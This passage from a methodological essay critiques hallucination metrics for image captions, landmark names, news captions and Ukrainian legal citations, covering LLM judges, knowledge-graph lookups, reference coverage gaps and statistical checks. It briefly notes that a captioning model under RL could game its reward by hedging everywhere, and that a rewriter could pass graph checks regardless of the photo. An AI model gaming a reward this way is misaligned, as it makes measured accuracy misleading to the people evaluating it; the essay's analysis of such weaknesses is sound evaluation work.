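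The judges then had to mark the exact wrong words. Gemini-3-Pro reached an F1 of 0.64 on planted errors but only 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 fell from 0.45 to 0.07. The best result on real errors was 0.13, from the open model Qwen3.5-397B, which found 16 percent of the wrong words. The task is hard partly because a judge that finds the right error but marks the neighbouring words gets no credit. That applies to planted errors too, so it doesn't explain the gap between planted and real errors.

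The judges ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for F1. Planted errors can therefore help to choose between judges, but scores on them greatly overestimate how many real errors a judge will catch.

SHEEP reports a similar result. As a judge, Gemma3 gave an acceptable label to 66 percent of the human-written answers and 46 to 57 percent of the model-written ones, depending on which model wrote them. The instructions asked human writers for a single, discoverable mistake, while a model's own mistakes can be vague or overlap.

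### OVFact: vision tools instead of a reference

Two recent designs avoid treating an incomplete reference as complete. One is OVFact, the metric by Wysoczańska and colleagues that uses vision tools instead of a reference. The tools are not limited to a fixed list of objects, and they rely on visual grounding, which means finding the part of the image that a phrase refers to. The bench in the Atomium photograph would pass if the tools could find it, even if no one had written it down. The metric also includes recall.

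Because OVFact needs no annotations, it can also filter training data. Wysoczańska and colleagues used it to reduce a large set of machine-written captions to between 20% and 40% of its original size. Models trained on the smaller set were more accurate than those trained on the full set, and no less descriptive.

Grounding moves the coverage gaps from the reference to the tools, because a detector that misses a distant bench leads to the same false hallucination flag as a reference caption that omits it. Grounding also works poorly for some named entities. A tool can look for a building made of steel spheres, but it cannot outline "Antwerp" as an object in the photograph.

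Tools do not guarantee a better judge either. Saito and colleagues tested UniHD, an earlier system in which a language model uses an object detector and a text reader. It had an AUROC of 62.6 on GPT-4o's sentences, while Llama-4 (109B) reached about 68 without any tools. This result is weak evidence about OVFact, which is newer and works differently.

### ClaimDiff-RL: a reference that suggests what to check

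*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) keeps the human caption but gives it a smaller role. Its test set has 160 images with human captions, and Gemini-3-Pro acts as the judge:

1. The judge compares the model's description with the human caption. It lists the contradictions, the claims found only in the description, and the facts found only in the caption.
2. It checks each contradiction and each extra claim against the image.
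3. It counts a claim as hallucinated only if the image contradicts it.

In the Atomium case, the judge would list the bench as an extra claim, find it in the photograph and pass it. It would count the dog as a hallucination but pass the scooter, because the image doesn't contradict it. It would count "Antwerp" only if it had learned where the Atomium is.

The human caption still affects the result. Without it, the judge flagged an average of 0.97 hallucinations per description instead of 1.52, and it flagged at least one in 77 descriptions instead of 111. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to the judge overlooking errors because it has fewer points to compare. That is plausible, but the totals alone do not rule out that some of the extra flags raised with the caption were wrong.

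If the explanation is right, the judge may never closely check the parts of a description that the reference doesn't cover, and so may miss a real hallucination there. CHAIR and OpenCHAIR have a different problem with gaps in the reference, which cause them to flag objects that are in the image.

A judge that is shown the image may still make little use of it. In ZINA's tests, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 29.4 at finding errors when it had both the image and a human caption, and 27.0 without the image. It apparently relied mostly on comparing the two texts, so omissions in the human caption are again a problem. The separate checking step in *ClaimDiff-RL* is meant to prevent this.

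Three experts reviewed about 300 of the judge's labels and found 87 percent correct. *ClaimDiff-RL* also compared the judge with GPT-5.2. The rank correlation between the two judges' counts was 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for omitted facts. The paper takes this as evidence that its conclusions do not depend on one judge. That is reasonable for averages over many descriptions, but a correlation of 0.54 means the two judges often disagree about which descriptions are the worst.

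### When judge, reference and captioner share a source

*ClaimDiff-RL* also uses the judge to train a captioning model. The model writes several descriptions of an image, and the judge's error counts determine the reward for each. In one version of the reward, the formula is

> reward = 1 − weighted errors ÷ (largest weight × number of differences found)

where the weights make serious errors more costly. A model could lower its error count by writing "possibly" everywhere, so the judge treats a hedge as an error when the image is clear, and a separate penalty applies to descriptions with too many hedges.

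During training, Gemini-3-Pro both writes the reference and acts as the judge. In the main experiments, the captioning model had also already learned from Gemini's descriptions of two million images. If the model has picked up one of Gemini's habitual mistakes, the same mistake may appear in the reference, leaving the judge no difference to check. The test set avoids this problem by using human captions, but Gemini-3-Pro is still the judge there, and it did poorly at detecting its own errors in HalDec-Bench. A judge and a reference from unrelated sources would make the measured improvement more convincing.

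People don't do this work because it would cost too much. The training set has 10,000 images, and the model writes eight descriptions for each. At 15 yuan per description, roughly the average in DetailVerifyBench, human checks for a single pass would cost about 1.2 million yuan.

Human labels have the advantage that, once they exist, they stay the same and anyone can reuse them. A company can change or withdraw a closed model, after which nobody can reproduce its verdicts exactly. Even a fixed model's verdicts can vary between runs if its answers are sampled randomly. Saito and colleagues had Llama-4 (109B) judge GPT-4o's sentences ten times with different chains of reasoning, and averaging the scores raised its AUROC from 71.1 to 75.0.

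Combining two different judges also helped in most cases. Llama-4 (109B) and GPT-5-mini together scored 73.9 on GPT-4o's sentences, 4.2 points more than the better of the two alone. On Gemini-3-Pro's sentences, the gain was only 1.7 points, to 57.9. Averaging can cancel out mistakes that differ between judges, but an error that both judges miss stays undetected.

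## Looking names up in a knowledge graph: a study of landmark descriptions

Some evaluations of image descriptions do not score names, because a photograph rarely contains enough information to check them. For *VELA*, Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate how correctly long descriptions reported objects, attributes and relationships, and told them to ignore proper nouns such as "Mt. Fuji". A description could therefore place Mount Fuji in the wrong country without receiving a lower rating.

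To check a name, a metric needs facts about particular things, which a list of object labels doesn't contain. A knowledge graph stores such facts as a network, in which each entity is a node and each relation is a labelled link between two nodes. A link and its two nodes form a triple, such as (Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka) or (Dhaka, capital of, Bangladesh). A program can follow these two links to work out that Lalbagh Fort is in Bangladesh.

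In *Beyond Generation*, Hossain (2025) used a knowledge graph to find and correct false names in landmark descriptions, and reported 31.8 percent fewer hallucinated entities after correction.

### From photograph to rewritten description

The system works in five steps:

1. Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small open vision-language model, describes the image. About 69 percent of the entity mentions in these first versions were wrong or invented.
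2. spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, extracts the names of places, buildings and organisations.
3. The program looks for each name in the graph, first by exact spelling. If that fails, it compares embeddings to find the node closest in meaning, and accepts the match if the similarity is at least 0.85.
4. For the names it has matched, the program checks the description's claims against the graph, such as which city a fort is in.
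5. The vision-language model receives the results in its prompt and rewrites the description.

Hossain wrote the graph's facts in three formats: triples, an indented tree that nests Dhaka under Lalbagh Fort, and a plain list of attributes. The system verified 73.2 percent of factual claims with the tree, 68.5 percent with triples and 61.8 percent with the list.

Steps 2 to 4 use only text. If the model calls a different fort "Lalbagh Fort in Dhaka", both names are in the graph and Lalbagh Fort is in Dhaka, so the description passes. This is a large gap, because mistaking one entity for another caused most of the wrong answers that Min and colleagues studied.

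### Three criteria and no rule for combining them

Hossain lists three criteria for a hallucinated entity: it is missing from the graph, its best match scores below 0.85, and the system cannot verify the claims about it. The paper does not state whether an entity had to meet one or all of them.

This choice can change which names the checker flags. Suppose a graph contains the Atomium, Brussels and Antwerp, but not Heysel, the part of Brussels where the Atomium stands. A model writes "the Atomium at Heysel, in Antwerp". If meeting one criterion is enough, the checker flags both the incorrect "Antwerp" and the correct "Heysel". If all three must apply, "Antwerp" passes because it is in the graph, and the checker flags only "Heysel". The criteria also don't specify whether the false link between the Atomium and Antwerp counts against one name or both.

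If absence from the graph means that no node has exactly the same spelling, absence alone is not enough to count an entity as hallucinated. In Hossain's example, spaCy returns "the Lalbagh fort", while the graph has "Lalbagh fort". Unless the program strips the article, the exact comparison fails and only the fuzzy match can find the name. Hossain probably meant that an entity is absent if it has neither an exact match nor a close one.

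### What a match of 0.85 means

Embeddings measure how related two phrases are, not whether they name the same thing. The names of two forts in one city might score higher than the old and new names of a single fort. A low threshold accepts wrong matches, and a high one flags correct names as hallucinations.

Comparing letters instead of meanings has its own failures. Miranda Paredes, Saavedra and Pizarro (2026), in *A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models*, match names with a spelling-based score and accept anything above 85 out of 100. For two single words, this score is twice the number of letters they share in the same order, divided by their total number of letters:

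> Austria and Australia: 2 × 7 ÷ 16 = 87.5% (match)
>
> Brussels and Bruxelles: 2 × 6 ÷ 17 = 70.6% (no match)

Two different countries match, while the English and French names of one city do not.

A correctly spelled name can still be ambiguous. In *Tanawpamana*, a benchmark on Philippine heritage sites, De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti (2026) found that "Rizal Monument" could refer to any of several monuments, so they standardised ambiguous names and added alternative ones by hand. A graph with only one entry for "Rizal Monument" would match a description of any of them, and might then replace the correct town with the wrong one.

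The matching rule can also change a score more than most model improvements do. *Good News, Everyone!* (2019), which introduced the *GoodNews* collection of captioned newspaper photographs, scored the same generated captions under two rules. With exact matching, 9.2 percent of the inserted names were correct. Counting partial matches as well, such as "Falletta" for "JoAnn Falletta", raised the figure to 21.2 percent.

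### From 55 to 38

On Hossain's 100 test images, the original descriptions contained 55 hallucinated entities and the rewritten ones contained 38. The relative reduction is

> (55 − 38) ÷ 55 = 17 ÷ 55 = 30.9%

The paper gives the same formula but reports 31.8 percent. No whole number of remaining entities produces that figure from a baseline of 55, since 38 gives 30.9 percent and 37 gives 32.7 percent. The discrepancy is under one percentage point, and sampling error is a much bigger concern.

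A rough check treats the two totals as independent Poisson counts, a standard model for events that happen at random. The variance of a Poisson count equals its expected value, so the standard error of the difference is approximately

> √(55 + 38) ≈ 9.6

The drop of 17 is about 1.8 standard errors, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a decrease of 36 to an increase of 2. The interval narrowly includes zero, so by this check chance could explain the result.

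But the counts are not independent, because both come from the same images. As with CHAIR rates, a paired test needs the change for each image. The standard error of the total change is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If 17 images each lost one hallucinated entity and the rest stayed the same, the standard error is √17, or about 4.1, and the drop is very unlikely to be chance. If instead five images lost three each and one lost two, it is √49, or 7, and the evidence is much weaker.

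That kind of clustering is likely, because a model that misidentifies a building will often get the city and country wrong too. Some rewrites may also have added false names, which would raise the standard error further. Hossain reports only the totals, so readers cannot run the paired test.

Hossain also reports that using all three formats left 27 percent fewer hallucinated entities than using triples alone, which is hard to reconcile with the headline result. If that comparison used the same 100 images, triples alone left about 38 ÷ 0.73 = 52 hallucinated entities, only three fewer than with no correction. Most of the benefit would then come from adding the tree and the list, although in the paper's example these repeat the facts in the triples.

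The totals also do not show how many names the rewritten descriptions contain. If the 69 percent error rate applies to these images, the original descriptions had at least 80 entity mentions. A rewrite that deleted a third of all names at random would remove about a third of the hallucinated ones without correcting anything.

### Correct names that the graph lacks

Hossain divided the dataset into three parts. In 60 percent of the images, the landmark is in the graph. Another 20 percent show landmarks deliberately left out of the graph, although it contains related higher-level entities, such as a city or country. The last 20 percent are everyday or ambiguous scenes.

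Leaving some landmarks out of the graph is a sensible way to test how the system handles unfamiliar places. It becomes a problem when the graph is also the reference, because a correct name for an omitted landmark is not in the graph and will usually score below 0.85. Counting that name as hallucinated assumes that the graph is complete (a closed-world assumption), although the researcher deliberately left it incomplete.

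The size of the effect depends on how often the model gets these names right. If the 100 test images follow the same split, 20 show landmarks missing from the graph. Suppose each description names one landmark and 31 percent of the names are right, in line with the 69 percent error rate. The checker would wrongly flag about six correct names. That is a small part of the 55, but more than a third of the drop of 17. If the rewriting step replaced those six names with phrases like "a fort in Dhaka", the count would fall by six, but the descriptions would be less informative.

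A better captioning model would do worse under this scoring. If it named all 20 landmarks correctly, all 20 names would be wrongly flagged. The everyday scenes have a similar problem, since a landmark graph is unlikely to contain the name on a shopfront.

Even for the other 60 percent, the graph's coverage is unclear. Hossain built the graph by hand and reports that nodes have 2.5 links on average and that related entities are at most three steps apart. These figures describe how well the entities are connected, but the paper does not report how many entities it contains.

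Building the graph by hand made sense because open datasets rarely include places like Lalbagh Fort. But any selection rule leaves gaps, which may be larger in some regions than others. De Leon and colleagues started from the official Philippine heritage registry and gave priority to sites with four major designations. Such sites make up 50.7 percent of their Metro Manila entries but only 6 of the 58 entries from Mindanao, in the south. A graph limited to these sites would wrongly flag correct names from Mindanao far more often than correct names from Metro Manila.

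### Correcting and scoring with the same graph

A rewriting program could ignore the photograph and always answer "This is Lalbagh Fort in Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh." Every name in that answer is in the graph, and every claim agrees with it. If hallucinations were identified using the graph alone, this program would reduce their count to zero on all 100 images.

Hossain's system is less crude, but it also rewrites text using names and facts from the graph. The new text will therefore tend to pass the graph's checks whether or not it fits the photograph, so part of any measured reduction in hallucination results from this design.

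The 38 remaining entities suggest that the effect was limited. Hardly any should have remained if the model had consistently used the graph's corrections and the scoring had relied only on the graph. Either the model often failed to use the corrections, or human annotators counted errors that a graph lookup could not detect.

*RelCheck* (2026) corrects descriptions with a knowledge base that it builds from the image itself, using an object detector and a model that answers questions about the picture. This bases the corrections on the photograph, but the circularity would return if the same tools also scored the result. *RelCheck* also tells the rewriting model that the list of relations may be incomplete, so a missing relation is not evidence of an error.

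Hossain's other measure, entity accuracy, has a different flaw:

> entity accuracy = (names matched to the graph + false names detected) ÷ all names in the description

Suppose a model describes the Atomium photograph as "the Eiffel Tower in Antwerp", and the checker flags both names as false. Entity accuracy is then (0 + 2) ÷ 2, or 100 percent, even though neither name is correct. The formula measures how well the checker sorts correct names from false ones, so Hossain's best result, 78.1 percent with the tree format, does not mean that 78.1 percent of the names in the descriptions were right.

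### What the hand annotation could settle

Hossain also writes that "All entities were manually annotated for reliability", which could resolve most of these objections. If the annotators judged each name against the photograph and could overrule the graph, they would have accepted correct names that the graph lacked and rejected a real fort's name on a picture of a different fort. The totals of 55 and 38 would then rest on human judgment, which would remove most of the circularity. If the annotators only checked that the program had applied its criteria correctly, all the objections would remain.

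The paper does not give enough detail to tell which of these happened. It does not report how many people annotated each name, how often they agreed, or what they did with places they did not recognise. It also does not report whether the annotators could see the photograph and the result of the graph lookup, or whether they knew which descriptions had been rewritten.

The most useful addition would be a table comparing the results of the graph lookup with the human judgments, separately for landmarks in the graph and landmarks missing from it. Readers could then count the wrong flags, which are names that the lookup flagged but people accepted. With 100 images, the table would take little extra work.

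Hossain calls the system a prototype and acknowledges its small dataset, hand-built graph and single captioning model. Researchers can use the system's intermediate outputs to trace an error to a particular step. The experiment is reasonable evidence that such a pipeline can remove some of the names it flags, but weak evidence that it removes about 31 percent of false names.

### Scoring names against one journalist's caption

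News captioning uses a different reference for names. The system receives a photograph and its accompanying article, and writes a caption for the photograph. In *MUNIChus*, a news captioning benchmark in nine languages, Chen, Plum and colleagues (2026) contrast the generic caption "A woman holding a trophy in front of a crowd" with the published one, which names the footballer Maren Mjelde and her club, Chelsea.

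The reference is normally the one caption that the newspaper printed. *Transform and Tell* (2020) uses what are now the usual measures. spaCy finds the names in both captions, and a program counts the exact matches:

> entity precision = matching names ÷ names in the generated caption
>
> entity recall = matching names ÷ names in the journalist's caption

The best system in that paper reached 22.2 percent precision and 18.7 percent recall on GoodNews. *Knowledge Completes the Vision* (You, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 32.9 percent precision and 31.9 percent recall for its system, MERGE.

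The two-thirds of MERGE's names that count as errors are not all hallucinated. One GoodNews photograph shows a New York housing complex, and the journalist's caption calls it "the complex" and gives its size and the surrounding streets. MERGE's caption is nearly the same but begins with the complex's name, Stuyvesant Town-Peter Cooper Village. The name is correct and makes the caption more useful, but it counts as an error because the journalist left it out.

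Chen and colleagues show a similar case. The published caption says that two boys, Joseph and Thomas, are walking because their mother was a nurse at "the hospice". GPT-4o's caption also names the hospice and a hill on the route, which the model probably took from the article. If a program extracted all four names, precision would be 50 percent, even if every name were right. Chen and colleagues did not use the entity measures because name extraction works poorly in Sinhala and Urdu.

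Miranda Paredes and colleagues use an F1 score for names that would penalize a description they call accurate. A BBC video shows migrants trying to cross the Channel, and the model Gemma 3 placed the scene in Wimereux, France. Both place names would count against the description because the BBC's text doesn't mention a town or country.

The same metric gave Gemma 3 a score of 0.314 on BBC videos and 0.059 on Chilean television, where the reference texts contain few names. Miranda Paredes and colleagues call the Chilean scores essentially uninformative and conclude that the metric needs references rich in names. They also exclude clips whose reference has no names, so the metric does not penalize invented names in descriptions of those clips.

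A human score would help show how much of the mismatch comes from the reference. *Good News, Everyone!* had two people write captions for 20 images, given the accompanying articles, and compared their captions with the published ones. The human captions scored 39.6 on CIDEr, a similarity metric. MERGE now scores 94.5 on GoodNews. The human sample is tiny and the image sets differ, but the gap suggests that a high score partly reflects learning how the newspaper writes captions. *Good News, Everyone!* did not report entity precision for the two people, which would have been a better guide to how many names a careful writer adds or omits.

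MERGE also draws on a knowledge base of names, pictures and background facts. Many of the entities in it come from GoodNews and from NYTimes800k, a larger collection from the same newspaper, and You and colleagues then tested MERGE on both. This is less circular than Hossain's design, because the output is still scored against the journalist's caption. But the knowledge base may cover the names in these test sets unusually well.

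You and colleagues tested for this with Visual News, a collection they had not used to build the knowledge base. The table gives F1 for names:

| Version of the system | GoodNews | NYTimes800k | Visual News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained captioning model | 29.8 | 29.2 | 27.1 |
| With the knowledge base | 32.3 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
| With article summaries | 30.0 | 31.0 | 28.4 |
| With both (MERGE) | 32.4 | 33.8 | 29.7 |

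Adding the knowledge base alone raised F1 by 2.5 points on GoodNews and 3.8 on NYTimes800k, but by just 0.02 on Visual News. When the system already had article summaries, adding the knowledge base raised F1 by 2.4, 2.8 and 1.3 points, respectively. This pattern is consistent with the knowledge base helping most where it already contains the right names, though the three collections also differ in other ways.

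## The same answers scored against two versions of a reference

Comparisons between different news collections can only hint at the effect of coverage. A cleaner test keeps the generated text fixed and changes only the reference. Volodymyr Ovcharov ran such a test in 2026. It used legal citations rather than image descriptions, but it isolates a problem that any lookup-based metric can have.

The reference is a graph of the statutes that Ukrainian courts cite. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (Ovcharov, 2026) describes a program that searches the national register of court decisions for phrases such as "Art. 625 of the Civil Code" and links each decision to the articles it cites. The register had about 100.7 million full texts by May 2026.

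### One set of answers, two snapshots

Ovcharov put 100 legal questions to four commercial language models, which gave 400 answers. A program extracted every statute article that an answer cited and looked it up in the graph:

> grounding score = cited articles found in the graph ÷ all cited articles

A model's score is the average over its answers, and one minus the score looks like a hallucination rate. The score measures only whether an article exists. Ovcharov's full definition also covers whether the article is relevant and was in force at the time, but the experiment did not compute either.

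Ovcharov scored the answers against one snapshot of the graph and then, about ten weeks later, against a much larger one from the same register. The answers, the extraction program and the formula stayed the same.

| | Earlier snapshot | Later snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Citation records | about 467,000 | about 331 million |
| Grounding scores of the four models | 0.791–0.855 | 0.989–0.999 |
| Apparent hallucination rate | 15–21% | 0.1–1.1% |

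The ranking of the four models changed too. If a researcher had scored a baseline against the earlier snapshot and a "corrected" system against the later one, they would have reported a reduction of at least 92 percent even if the answers were identical.

The first version of Ovcharov's study used only the earlier snapshot and reported hallucination rates of 13 to 21 percent for five systems. Its conclusion said the graph had 502 million links, which is the size of the full extraction. The snapshot used for scoring had less than a thousandth as many.

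The rates seemed believable at the time. They were close to a published rate for legal tools in another country, and a system that looked up court decisions before answering performed best, as one would expect. The differences between areas of law also seemed plausible. Every citation to the Constitution passed, while some models scored as low as 0.46 in family law. A possible explanation is that courts at all levels cite the Constitution, while lower courts settle most family disputes. That may be true, but it explains which articles were in the graph rather than which ones the models invented.

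### Why rarely cited articles disappear first

To test whether coverage alone could explain the low scores, Ovcharov drew random samples of records from the later snapshot and scored the answers against each sample. Samples the size of the earlier snapshot reproduced its scores to within 0.018. The simulation used nothing from the earlier snapshot except its number of records.

The mathematics is short. Suppose the full graph has k records of courts citing an article, and each record has a chance p of ending up in the sample. The chance that one record is left out is 1 − p, and the chance that all k are left out is (1 − p)^k. The article therefore survives with probability

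> 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.01, an article with one record has a 1 percent chance of surviving, while an article with 100 records has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The last column of the table uses the actual ratio between the two snapshots, about one record in 700.

| Records in the full graph | Chance of surviving, p = 1% | Chance of surviving, p = 0.14% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
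| 10 | 10% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 76% |
| 10,000 | virtually 100% | virtually 100% |

At the actual ratio, an article needed about 490 records to have an even chance of surviving. Courts have cited Article 185 of the Criminal Code, on theft, in 3.3 million decisions, so even a tiny sample will contain it. A model that cites only such articles gets a perfect score, but a model that cites the obscure provision that decides a case will probably lose points for it. With a sparse graph, the score largely measures how common a model's citations are in court decisions.

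This also explains why scores near 0.8 were possible with a graph that had lost over 99 percent of its records. Models mostly cite well-known articles, and those remained in the graph. Reference coverage depends only on what the models mention, so it can be far higher than the share of all real articles in the reference.

In the simulation, all the models came within 0.05 of their final scores at about 9.6 million records and within 0.02 at about 54 million. The earlier snapshot was about one-twentieth of the size needed to meet even the looser standard. These thresholds apply only to this register and these answers. They are also approximate, because the simulation draws records independently, whereas a real program collects whole decisions, often court by court or year by year. Missing an entire family court, for example, would remove many related articles at once. Ovcharov did not test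 such patterns, so the close match to the old scores supports the explanation at one graph size but not necessarily at others.

### Checking the flags against the statute book

A larger graph could also give higher scores because it accepts more false citations. Ovcharov used a separate registry, built from the texts of the statutes, to find out which snapshot was right.

For the earlier snapshot, the check covered the 54 different citations flagged for LEX Chat, the system that looked up court decisions. The registry initially contained only 32 of them. The other 22 appeared after Ovcharov imported the missing Family Code and Labour Code. All 54 flags were therefore wrong. If Ovcharov had stopped at the first lookup, 41 percent of them would have seemed correct, because the registry was also incomplete.

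In the first version of the study, Ovcharov found this result reassuring and called the metric conservative, meaning that it flags too much but misses no fabrication. Ovcharov withdraws this claim in the later version, because the 54 wrong flags don't measure how many fabrications the metric missed. They show only that a flag from the earlier snapshot was no evidence of fabrication, at least for this system. Ovcharov did not check the other models' flags in the same way, although the later snapshot contains nearly everything those models cited.

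The later snapshot lacked only 4 of 1,108 different citations:

| Flagged citation | What the registry shows |
|---|---|
| Housing Code, Article 393 | the code ends at Article 193 |
| Civil Code, Article 1522 | the code ends at Article 1308 |
| Labour Code, Article 210 | a current article, but no decision in the graph cites it |
| Labour Code, Article 261 | no text in any edition, though the code runs to Article 265 |

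The Housing Code and Civil Code citations are fabricated, and Article 210 is missing from the graph. Ovcharov could not classify Article 261. At least half of the later snapshot's flags were therefore correct, compared with none of the 54 from the earlier one.

Four flags are too few for a precise estimate, and the graph probably accepts some false citations because a program extracted its entries from messy text. Ovcharov counts 1,562 different constitutional articles in the full extraction, although Ukraine's Constitution has only 161. An invented citation to "Article 170 of the Constitution" might therefore match an entry that began as a typing error in a court decision. The program also ignores laws cited by name instead of by code, so a model could invent those without affecting its score. The true fabrication rate is probably somewhat higher than the rate measured against the later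 snapshot, but nothing in the evidence suggests it is as high as 15 percent.

### A system that shared its source with the reference

LEX Chat scored highest in the first version of the study, at 0.873. It retrieves passages from the register of court decisions before it answers, and the graph comes from the same register. If courts often cite an article, LEX Chat is likely to retrieve it and the graph is likely to contain it. Part of its lead would therefore reflect this overlap, whether or not its citations were more accurate. The landmark study had a related problem, because it used the same graph to correct names and to help identify false ones.

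With the later snapshot, LEX Chat's lead over the weakest system shrank to 0.011. It also gave no citations to check for 21 of the 100 questions, compared with 6 to 9 for the other models. Ovcharov excluded it from the main comparison and saw no fair way to include it without a reference from an unrelated source. Because LEX Chat had the lowest figure, excluding it changed the reported range from 13–21 percent to 15–21 percent.

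### A ranking that chance could explain

Ovcharov then used a bootstrap to check whether 100 questions were enough to rank the four remaining models. A bootstrap draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the scores. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference between two models depends on which questions were in the test. If the middle 95 percent of the recalculated differences includes zero, the test does not reliably show which of the two scores higher.

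The test found no significant difference between any pair at any graph size. This is unsurprising with the later snapshot, where the best and worst scores are only 0.010 apart. With the earlier one they are 0.064 apart, which would look like a clear ranking in a results table. Because a gap that wide was not significant, its standard error must be roughly 0.03 or more.

Ovcharov concludes that a sparse graph separates models by the wrong property and a dense graph does not separate them at all. The bootstrap supports only part of this conclusion, because the sparse graph did not reliably separate the models either. A test with more questions might separate them, but against the earlier snapshot it would mainly measure more precisely how often courts cite each model's choices. Against the later snapshot, it might confirm a real difference of 0.008, which few users would care about.

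### Invented, repealed or missing

Article 261 shows why a missing article is hard to interpret. The registry contained Articles 263 and 265 of the Labour Code but had no text for 261, 262 or 264. Ovcharov suspected that parliament had repealed them, which would leave no text to store, but the registry could equally have failed to collect the old text.

The Ombudsman of Ukraine's *kodeks zakoniv pro praczyu ukrayiny* (2026), a copy of the Labour Code as of January 2026, has a note in place of Article 261 recording that a law of 15 December 1993 removed it. The same law removed Articles 262 and 264, and the removed articles exactly match the gaps in the registry. An English translation of the code on Legislationline has the same notes.

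Article 261 once existed, but it had been out of force for more than 30 years when a model cited it. The model may have learned it from an old text, or it may have produced a random number that happened to match a repealed article. The citation is wrong for a question about current law in both cases, but more recent training data could help with outdated knowledge and might do nothing about random numbers. The four flags therefore consist of two inventions, one repealed article and one gap in the graph, and the metric scores all four the same way.

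Researchers who look up names in Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, face the same ambiguity and have drawn opposite conclusions from similar figures. *MAKIEval* (2025), a test of language models' cultural knowledge, could not match 26 to 36 percent of the names that models produced to Wikidata entries, depending on the topic. A manual review of the unmatched names found clear signs of hallucination, including nonexistent books, songs and dishes. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) built a knowledge base from a model's output, and 36.8 percent of a sample of 1,000 entities were not in Wikidata. The paper presents the missing entities as a benefit, because the model supplies knowledge of obscure things that human editors have not covered.

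Both explanations could be partly right. Of the missing entities in the model-built base, 62.5 percent appear in it only once, compared with 55.6 percent of all entities. This rarity does not show whether they are real, because editors are more likely to overlook an obscure village and a model is unlikely to invent the same village twice.

It is safer to treat a failed lookup as a reason to investigate. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) did this when looking for invented references in research on computing education. It searched an academic database for 904 references and found no matching title for 239. These were only candidates, because the database might not have indexed the work or a program might have misread the title. The study counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and the reference contained demonstrably false details.

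This caution matters most when fabrication is rare. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports an estimate that one paper in 277 contained a fabricated reference in early 2026. If each paper has around 50 references and each affected paper has one fabrication, about one reference in 14,000 is fabricated. A check against a database that lacked 1 percent of real works would then wrongly flag about 140 real references for every fabricated one.

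### When the old version is gone

Nobody can now repeat the first half of Ovcharov's experiment, which scored the answers against the earlier snapshot, because a routine update overwrote that snapshot with the later one. The earlier snapshot's record count is known because the first version of the study quoted it, but its number of court decisions is a later approximation. Other researchers can still score the answers against the later snapshot and random samples of it.

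The metric becomes more accurate as the graph grows, without any change to its definition, and the first version described this as an advantage. But the growth also means that scores from March and June are not comparable, even if both papers name the same graph. Ovcharov recommends publishing the number of records, the number of decisions and the collection date with every score. Saving a copy of the graph would be better still, because nobody can use a date to reconstruct data that no longer exist.

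Public knowledge bases change in the same way, sometimes because researchers write about what is missing. Razniewski and colleagues decline to give a real example of a missing entity because readers of their earlier papers had filled in the gaps. A researcher who rechecks a model's "hallucinated" names a year later may find that some are now in the knowledge base.

The opposite problem is a reference that stays fixed while the world changes. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the stored answers in five sets of factual questions with current information. Among questions whose answers change over time, 24 to 64 percent of the stored answers were out of date by July 2025. For example, one set still gave China as the most populous country after India had overtaken it. Models lost points for a correct current answer on 8 to 24 percent of these questions, depending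 on the model and the set.

Those figures are probably too high. A program searched the web for the current answers, and a manual check judged about 90 percent of them correct, so some stored answers only seem outdated because the program found a wrong answer. The 64 percent figure is particularly suspicious because it comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where random guesses would disagree with the stored answers only half the time.

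BoolQ also provides a second example of a shared source, because each question comes with a passage that may be old. Without the passage, the model Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the stored answers. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the passage, it agreed with the stored answers 12.2 points more often than with current facts. An outdated source made the model look better against an equally outdated reference, much as LEX Chat benefited from sharing the court register.

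### From statutes to photographs

Rarity also matters when image descriptions name places. Someone who builds a landmark graph from travel articles will almost certainly include the Atomium but may well miss a village chapel, so a correct mention of the chapel would be wrongly flagged as a hallucination. The survival formula does not apply directly to entries selected by hand, because the omissions are not random and may depend more on region or language than on fame.

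There is some evidence of this problem for pictures. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about entities in images by searching Wikipedia and Wikidata. Of 1,200 wrong answers, 26 percent concerned an entity that was missing from both. Accuracy was 74.3 percent for entities whose Wikipedia pages had over 10,000 views a month and 41.2 percent for those with under 100. A second system showed nearly the same drop. The paper treats this as confirmation that the source material is to blame, but that does not follow, because both systems may also be worse at recognising obscure buildings.

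For most landmark graphs there is no version 700 times larger to compare with, so researchers have to estimate what is missing. *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (2019) does this for groups of Wikidata entries, such as cathedrals in Mexico, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose editors' changes involve 60 cathedrals in one month and 50 in the next, with 30 in both. The simplest estimate of the total is

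> 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Edits from the two months cover 80 different cathedrals, so about 20 are still unseen. This estimate assumes that editors are equally likely to work on any cathedral. In practice they return to the famous ones, which increases the overlap and makes the list look more complete than it is. The paper therefore compares several more elaborate estimators that use many months of edits.

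Statutes are easier to check than names in one respect, because the articles of a code are numbered. A citation to Article 393 must be false if the code ends at Article 193. Buildings are not numbered in this way, and no official list could prove that a chapel does not exist.

A photograph, however, contains evidence that does not depend on the graph. If a board by the door gives the chapel's name, an annotator can confirm the name even though the graph lacks it. An annotator can also use the picture to reject a name that is in the graph. Even a complete landmark graph would not catch the name of the wrong fort, just as the court graph does not catch a real but irrelevant article. Such mix-ups were the most common error in the tests by Min and colleagues. A landmark metric that only checked whether names exist could therefore reach scores near 0.99, like those from the later snapshot, while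 missing most of the false identifications.

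## How gaps in the reference distort a reported reduction

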